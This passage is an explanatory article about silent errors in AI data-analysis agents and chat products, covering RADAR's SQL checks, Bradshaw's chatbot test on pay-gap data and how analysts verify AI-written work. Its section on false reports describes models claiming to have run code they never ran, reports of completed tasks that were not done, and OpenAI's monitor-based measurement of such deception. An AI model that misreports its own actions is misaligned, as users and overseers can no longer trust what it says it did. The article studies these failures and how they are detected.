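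One task asked for two rankings, each with five entries, to appear side by side. The agent in the original comparison joined them without saying which row belonged with which. Invented data in pandas show what happens:

```python
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.DataFrame({"rank": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5],
                      "by_sales": list("ABCDE")})
profit = pd.DataFrame({"rank": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5],
                       "by_profit": list("CAFBG")})
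unpaired = sales.merge(profit, how="cross")
paired = sales.merge(profit, on="rank")
print(len(unpaired), len(paired))
```

The program prints 25 for the unpaired version, which combines every row of one table with every row of the other (5 × 5), and 5 for the paired version, which matches rows by rank. Both are valid operations, so neither raises an error. RADAR's software has a record that each table has five rows, so it stops a query that joins them without a pairing condition and prompts the model either to supply one or to specify that the query should return every combination. In this task, the model then paired the entries by rank.

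Another check concerns filters. Suppose a column of countries contains only "USA" and "Canada", and the model writes a query for rows where the country is "United States". The query would normally run and return nothing, and a later step might report total sales of zero. RADAR rejects the query and returns the column's two values so the model can correct the name.

Rejecting the filter is safe only if the software has read every value in the column. If it has read only the first hundred rows of a large table, "United States" could still appear further down. RADAR therefore rejects the filter only when its list has as many different values as the column. Otherwise it lets the query run. If the query returns no rows, the software examines the values involved and gives the model a diagnosis, but it does not block the result, because an empty result can be correct.

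In a third example, a join silently dropped a year. An inner join keeps only rows that have a match in both tables, so a year missing from one table disappears from the result. RADAR had already recorded an inspection of the data that revealed the missing year, and the model used this to repair the analysis.

None of these checks requires the software to understand the question, so they can catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, which a review by the same model may miss. But they apply only to forms of SQL that the software can analyse, and only when it has the necessary records. Otherwise, the software skips the check.

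### Fewer transformation errors, nearly as many wrong selections

Across the three benchmarks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, 28.6% fewer than DS-STAR's 405. It also delivered a result more often. Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one of five categories. The table shows two, wrong transformation and wrong scope or selection.

| Outcome | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 405 | 289 |
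| Tasks with no result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered results (%) | 41.8 | 28.1 |
| Wrong transformation, share of delivered results (%) | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| Wrong scope or selection, share of delivered results (%) | 17.6 | 15.6 |

Transformation errors include faulty joins like the one with 25 rows. The percentages correspond to about 120 such errors for DS-STAR and 38 for RADAR, a drop that accounts for roughly 70% of the total reduction. Errors of scope or selection, such as using the wrong rows or the wrong source, fell only from about 171 to 161, so their share of silent errors rose from 42% for DS-STAR to 56% for RADAR.

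Yan and colleagues do not explain why these errors hardly changed, but RADAR's design suggests a reason. In terms of the two-factor formula, it checks only the parts of the formulation that the data can contradict. RADAR can reject a filter for "United States" because that value conflicts with the data. If the question is about the United States and the model filters for "Canada", the query is wrong, but RADAR finds no conflict because "Canada" is in the column. The same is true if the model selects 2023 instead of 2024, or includes cancelled orders that should have been left out. Catching such errors requires interpreting the question, which RADAR leaves to the language model.

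RADAR may also have prevented more wrong selections than the figures show, because each error has only one main category. If it prevented a faulty join in a run that also had a wrong selection, that run would then have been counted as a wrong selection.

The researchers removed parts of RADAR one at a time to see which mattered. Removing the runtime checks, along with the feedback and repairs that go with them, raised silent errors from 289 to 377. Removing only the detailed exploration of the files at the start raised them to 409, about as many as DS-STAR had. Most of RADAR's advantage therefore depended on giving the model the right information before it wrote any queries, and the checks could not make up for missing information.

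The paper's main text does not state whether people or a language model assigned the audit's categories, or how often two judges agreed. The group that designed RADAR also carried out the audit, and assigning the categories takes judgement because a wrong join can look like a wrong selection. The total number of silent errors is easier to trust than the categories, since the benchmarks determine which runs score zero. The audit excludes runs that earned partial credit, though these may also contain errors that a user would miss.

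All the runs in the audit used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On KramaBench, Yan and colleagues also compared agents using two OpenAI models. RADAR scored 0.723 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.738 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.460 with the older GPT-4.1-mini, beating all six competing agents with each model. On DABStep, its accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 32.9% for DS-STAR, though it did slightly worse on the 72 easy tasks (80.6% compared with 86.1%). RADAR's accuracy advantage therefore doesn't depend on one model, but nobody knows whether the pattern of errors would be the same with another.

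Even with the additional checking, RADAR was faster and cheaper than DS-STAR on KramaBench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It took an average of 89 seconds per task, compared with 307 for DS-STAR, and cost $1.16 for the whole set, compared with $3.47.

RADAR sends its warnings to the model, which then tries again, so the user normally sees only the final result. This helps explain why fewer runs ended without an answer, but it also makes the failures that do reach the user more likely to be silent. If we count only silent errors and missing results, 92% of RADAR's failures were silent (289 of 313), compared with 83% of DS-STAR's (405 of 489). RADAR's users would receive fewer wrong results but have less reason to suspect the ones that remain.

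## Use in everyday products and checking by people

Most people who use a code interpreter do so in a chat product, where they see a finished reply and can usually open the code behind it. They benefit from the code only if the product ran it and the reply reports its output correctly. They also have to notice if the program answers a different question from the one they asked.

### An answer with no code behind it

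In September 2025 Paul Bradshaw, who teaches data journalism at Birmingham City University, uploaded about 10,000 rows of data on the gender pay gap at British companies to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. He asked each product questions about the data and described the results in *I tested AI tools on data analysis* on the Online Journalism Blog. The products generally calculated accurately when they ran code, but they did not always run it.

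One question was what proportion of companies had a pay gap in favour of women. Without running any code, ChatGPT answered that 2,361 of 14,036 companies did, or about 16.8%. This was wrong. The division is correct, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. The total was a better clue, because it was about 4,000 more than the number of rows in the file.

The reply also included an offer to show "the exact code used", although no code had been used. Bradshaw therefore tells users to ignore any claims about code in a reply and look for the product's sign that code ran. At the time of his test, ChatGPT put a </> symbol at the end of the reply, Gemini had a "Show code" button, Copilot had a button labelled "Analysis", and Claude showed an expandable strip labelled "Analyzed data". If the sign is missing, he recommends asking again and telling the model to use code.

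A user can also pick a feature that isn't meant for calculation. Excel's COPILOT function lets someone type a request into a cell, such as `=COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100)`, and returns a model's response in the spreadsheet. On its support page *COPILOT Function*, Microsoft tells users to avoid the function for numerical calculations and recommends Excel's own formulas, such as SUM and AVERAGE, for any task that requires accuracy or reproducibility. Microsoft also warns against using it for work with legal, regulatory or compliance implications, according to ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel*.

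Much like PAL, this advice has the model interpret text and ordinary software calculate. The similar names make this division easy to miss, since the Copilot in Bradshaw's test did run code. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* reports that Microsoft is withdrawing the function and has not given a reason. Office Watch guesses that it cost too much to run, so the withdrawal is not evidence about how well it calculated.

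### False reports of completed work

In the pay-gap test, ChatGPT could have run code but didn't. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that o3 had claimed to run code when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document on GPT-5's safety tests, that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't.

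OpenAI classifies such replies as deception, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions. It suggests that reinforcement learning can teach this behaviour, since convincingly claiming to have completed a task may earn the same reward as completing it.

To counter this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or completely impossible and rewarded it for admitting it could not finish them. Some coding tasks needed a network connection that was missing, and in other tasks the tools were switched off or returned errors. In tests on coding tasks, OpenAI classified 17% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 47% for o3. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% and 61%. The training and the tests used similar situations, so the improvement may be smaller in unfamiliar ones.

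OpenAI also ran a monitor over conversations representative of real use. The monitor, which read the models' chains of thought, flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of conversations, 81% of its flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. These figures allow a rough correction:

deceptive responses ≈ flagged responses × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of deception caught

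The estimated deception rates are about 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5, assuming the monitor worked equally well on the representative conversations. These rates include every type of deception, some of it minor, so the share involving false claims about code must be lower.

More recent models seem to make fewer false reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test of misleading statements in the final replies to coding tasks, including false reports of completed actions, tool access and verification. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge that it was missing ten times as often as Astra.

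A ratio does not show how often the better model still misleads users. OpenAI chose coding tasks to provoke dishonest replies and left out the standard instructions its products include to prevent them, so the rates in the test should be higher than in normal use. OpenAI also tested its own models, which makes the results weaker evidence than those of an independent test.

Even when a product shows that a tool ran, the user may need to check what the tool did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists a deceptive behaviour labelled "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1. The label suggests that the model ran a calculation where it should have cited a source. A user who saw only that a tool had run could think the answer was better supported than it was.

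### Error messages that became a news story

When code does run, the model usually still writes the reply, and it may leave out or misread what happened. In the eye study, for example, a summary did not mention that the first script had crashed. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), independent researcher Wei Wu describes more extreme cases from a personal assistant that Wu developed. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which use language models, and sends the results to its user through messaging apps. The paper examines 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which part of the assistant failed while every automatic indicator looked normal.

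In four of the incidents, the assistant delivered invented content. One involved a nightly job that condensed about 290 notes and then had a model look for themes across them. A malformed character in text collected from the web cut off one of the job's requests, and the server returned an error. The program printed its error messages to the same channel as its results, so the next step stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it had come from the notes. The model then wrote an analysis of a supposed crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the user received it as a routine digest.

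The server reported the original error, but the program hid it by storing the message as data. The most important repair was a single redirection operator that sent error messages to a separate channel. Reading the stored text before the model summarised it would also have exposed the problem, because error messages don't look like notes.

In another incident, the model call for a weekly review failed, and a simple backup script assembled leftover headings into something that looked like a review. The script also falsely recorded that a model had written it. The result was plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks.

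For months, 67 of the assistant's 827 automatic checks ran no code because the software looked for their instructions in the wrong field. Python runs an empty program without an error, so all 67 passed. The problem came to light when Wei Wu deliberately introduced a fault that a new check should have caught but didn't. A passing result is therefore useful only if someone has established that the check can fail.

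A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures, for example because a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. The 4,286 software tests found almost none, partly because any failure they caught would not have entered the collection. The operator set aside half an hour a week to read the output, so 70% may be unusually high. Failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

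These figures cover one system over eight weeks, and Wei Wu does not claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. The developer and Claude classified the incidents without independent judges, and Claude also drafted the paper. The collection omits undiscovered failures. It shows how an error message can turn into a believable report, but not how often this happens in ChatGPT or other data-analysis products. This could also happen wherever a program's output goes straight into a model's prompt.

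### Correct calculations for the wrong question

Most of the mistakes that Bradshaw found came from code that ran as written. One question was which company had the biggest pay gap. In the file, a positive number means that men earn more on average and a negative one that women do. The following program uses three of the companies:

```python
gaps = {"Gower Timber": 100.0,
        "Robert Price & Sons": 100.0,
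        "Senior Salmon": -549.7}
print(max(gaps, key=gaps.get))
print(max(gaps, key=lambda name: abs(gaps[name])))
```

The first `print` line finds the highest number and returns Gower Timber. The second ignores the minus sign and returns Senior Salmon, where women's mean hourly pay was 549.7% higher than men's. None of the four products identified Senior Salmon. Three named only Gower Timber, which came before Robert Price & Sons alphabetically, while Claude reported that the two companies tied.

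Neither calculation checks whether the numbers make sense. A mean gap of 100% would imply that the women at the company earned nothing, so the two values of 100 may come from reporting mistakes or from companies with no female staff. A correct program would still use such a value unchanged, as it would the missing sensor reading stored as 0.

Another question was how many companies had the industry code 82990. Some companies list several codes in one cell, and all four products avoided counting only the cells that contained nothing else. Bradshaw notes that most people make that mistake on their first attempt in a spreadsheet. Copilot split each list into separate codes and looked for an exact match, but some codes had an invisible line break in front of them. A short example shows the effect:

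```python
codes = "16100,\n82990"
print("82990" in codes)
print("82990" in codes.split(","))
```

This prints `True` and then `False`. The first test looks for the code anywhere in the text, while the second compares it with the separate entries, one of which still begins with the line break (`\n`). Copilot's method looks stricter and would be better if a short code could also appear inside a longer one. The right method depends on how the companies entered their codes, which can't be determined from the program alone. In a different conversation, Copilot wrote a program that gave the correct result.

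The products also gave different counts of the companies in Birmingham. ChatGPT and Gemini searched the address column for the city's name, and Copilot searched the postcode column for it as well. Claude also counted postcodes that began with B and a digit, and found 380 companies. Bradshaw considered this the best of the four methods, though all of them would count an office on a Birmingham Road in another city. Claude's list also included 24 companies in the Solihull area and 16 in the Redditch area. These are separate towns, so at least a tenth of the total was doubtful, even before considering errors from street names.

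None of the products gave a correct answer when asked for the biggest pay gap among football clubs. Gemini selected companies with the industry code for sports clubs, while Copilot and GPT-5 searched company names. Claude also searched names, but its search terms included "limited", "plc" and "company", so it hardly filtered anything. GPT-4o, the older of the two ChatGPT models tested, asked how to identify the clubs, then warned that some might appear under corporate names.

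Earlier questions could also change a later answer. When Bradshaw asked for the typical gap across all companies, Copilot first used only those with a particular industry code, because his previous question was about that code. In June 2026 he added that Anthropic names ambiguity as one of the main causes of inaccurate answers when its own staff use AI for analytics.

The test covered one file and models that have since been replaced, so it can't show how often current products make such mistakes. It does give some idea of what a user would have to inspect to find them.

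| Question | Mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of companies with a gap favouring women | ChatGPT gave counts without running code | No code symbol, or a total larger than the file |
| Company with the biggest gap | All four products missed the largest negative value | Both ends of the sorted column |
| Companies with an industry code | Copilot missed codes that followed a line break | The original text in the column |
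| Companies in Birmingham | All four searches could match street names | The code, or a sample of the matching addresses |
| Biggest gap among football clubs | Claude's filter accepted names containing "limited" | The search terms in the code, or the number of matches |
| Typical gap for all companies | Copilot first used only one industry | The number of companies in the calculation |

Bradshaw concludes that only people who understand the code can tell whether it answers their question, and he advises everyone else not to use AI for data analysis. His examples seem to support a weaker conclusion, because each mistake in the table could also show up in a count, a sorted list or a few rows of data. Interpreting these requires knowing the data more than knowing Python, though users still have to think of asking for them. The product must also run code to produce them, since otherwise it may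 invent the count.

### How analysts check an AI-written analysis

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu and colleagues observed analysts checking analyses that an AI system had written. They prepared realistic questions and AI-generated answers, and built a prototype tool for the analysts. The analysts often made quick sanity checks on the data. A similar check would be to compare ChatGPT's count of 14,036 companies with the size of the file.

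Experience with data analysis was often indispensable for understanding the AI system's work. In particular, the analysts had to understand sums, averages and counts to verify how it had grouped the data and what it had calculated for each group. An invented example shows why. Suppose one company has 50 employees and a pay gap of 20%, and another has 5,000 employees and a gap of 2%. The average for the two companies is 11%. If each company counts in proportion to its staff, the average is about 2.2%:

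(50 × 20 + 5,000 × 2) ÷ 5,050 ≈ 2.2

A program can calculate either figure correctly in one line. Someone who reads "the average pay gap is 11%" and assumes it describes a typical employee has misunderstood the result. To notice the mistake, they need to know that the program gave both companies equal weight.

This study observed how people check analyses but did not measure what share of errors they catch. It also dates from 2023, before models could routinely work through a long series of programs. Its findings may not apply to current data-analysis agents, because reviewing an agent's work on dozens of files is a much larger task than checking a few lines of code.

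Gu and colleagues recommend that analysts clearly distinguish what the AI system produced from what it did not. This can be difficult in a chat reply, where a number printed by Python appears in the same paragraph as the model's interpretation, such as Claude's explanation of the reversed hazard ratio in the eye study.

### Who gains from visible code

Experts benefit from being able to read the program. In Bradshaw's test, the code let him see why the products counted different numbers of companies in Birmingham. From the four totals alone, he would have known that the totals differed, but not which addresses each product had included. He could also correct a specific rule instead of asking the same question again.

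People who can't read the code may still benefit from more accurate answers. But a "Show code" button may make an answer look as if someone had verified it, so they check it less. Whether this outweighs the gain in accuracy depends on how many errors they would otherwise have caught. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong without code and 8 wrong with it. If a user catches 5 of the 20 errors, 15 get through. If code makes the same user stop checking, 8 get through. The user would be worse off with code only if they had previously caught more than 12 of the 20 errors.

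Someone with little knowledge of the data is unlikely to catch that many mistakes, so running code probably helps them even if they never open it. The comparison is less favourable if they would otherwise have asked a colleague who knows the data well and would have found most of the mistakes. It is also less favourable if having code encourages them to attempt more difficult analyses, where the model makes more formulation errors.

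Bradshaw's test does not measure the effect of reassurance, because he understood the code himself. A direct experiment would give people answers with planted errors, some with the code visible and some without, and record how many errors they found and how confident they were. It would need to include people who do not program, since they are the most likely to be misled by visible code.

A product could help these users without teaching them Python. It could state in words which columns and rows it used, how it treated missing values and how many records remained after each step. Ordinary software would have to take the counts from the program's run, because a model can write a convincing description of a calculation that never happened. The user might then notice that "all companies" meant one industry, but might still overlook an unfamiliar column or a misleading average.

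Bradshaw also sees a possible benefit for people who already know how to analyse data. They can become so absorbed in technical details that they miss larger problems, and handing over some of the programming could give them more time to question the method. They would benefit only if they used that time to check the work. In his test, that would have meant deciding what counts as a football club before asking for the biggest gap.
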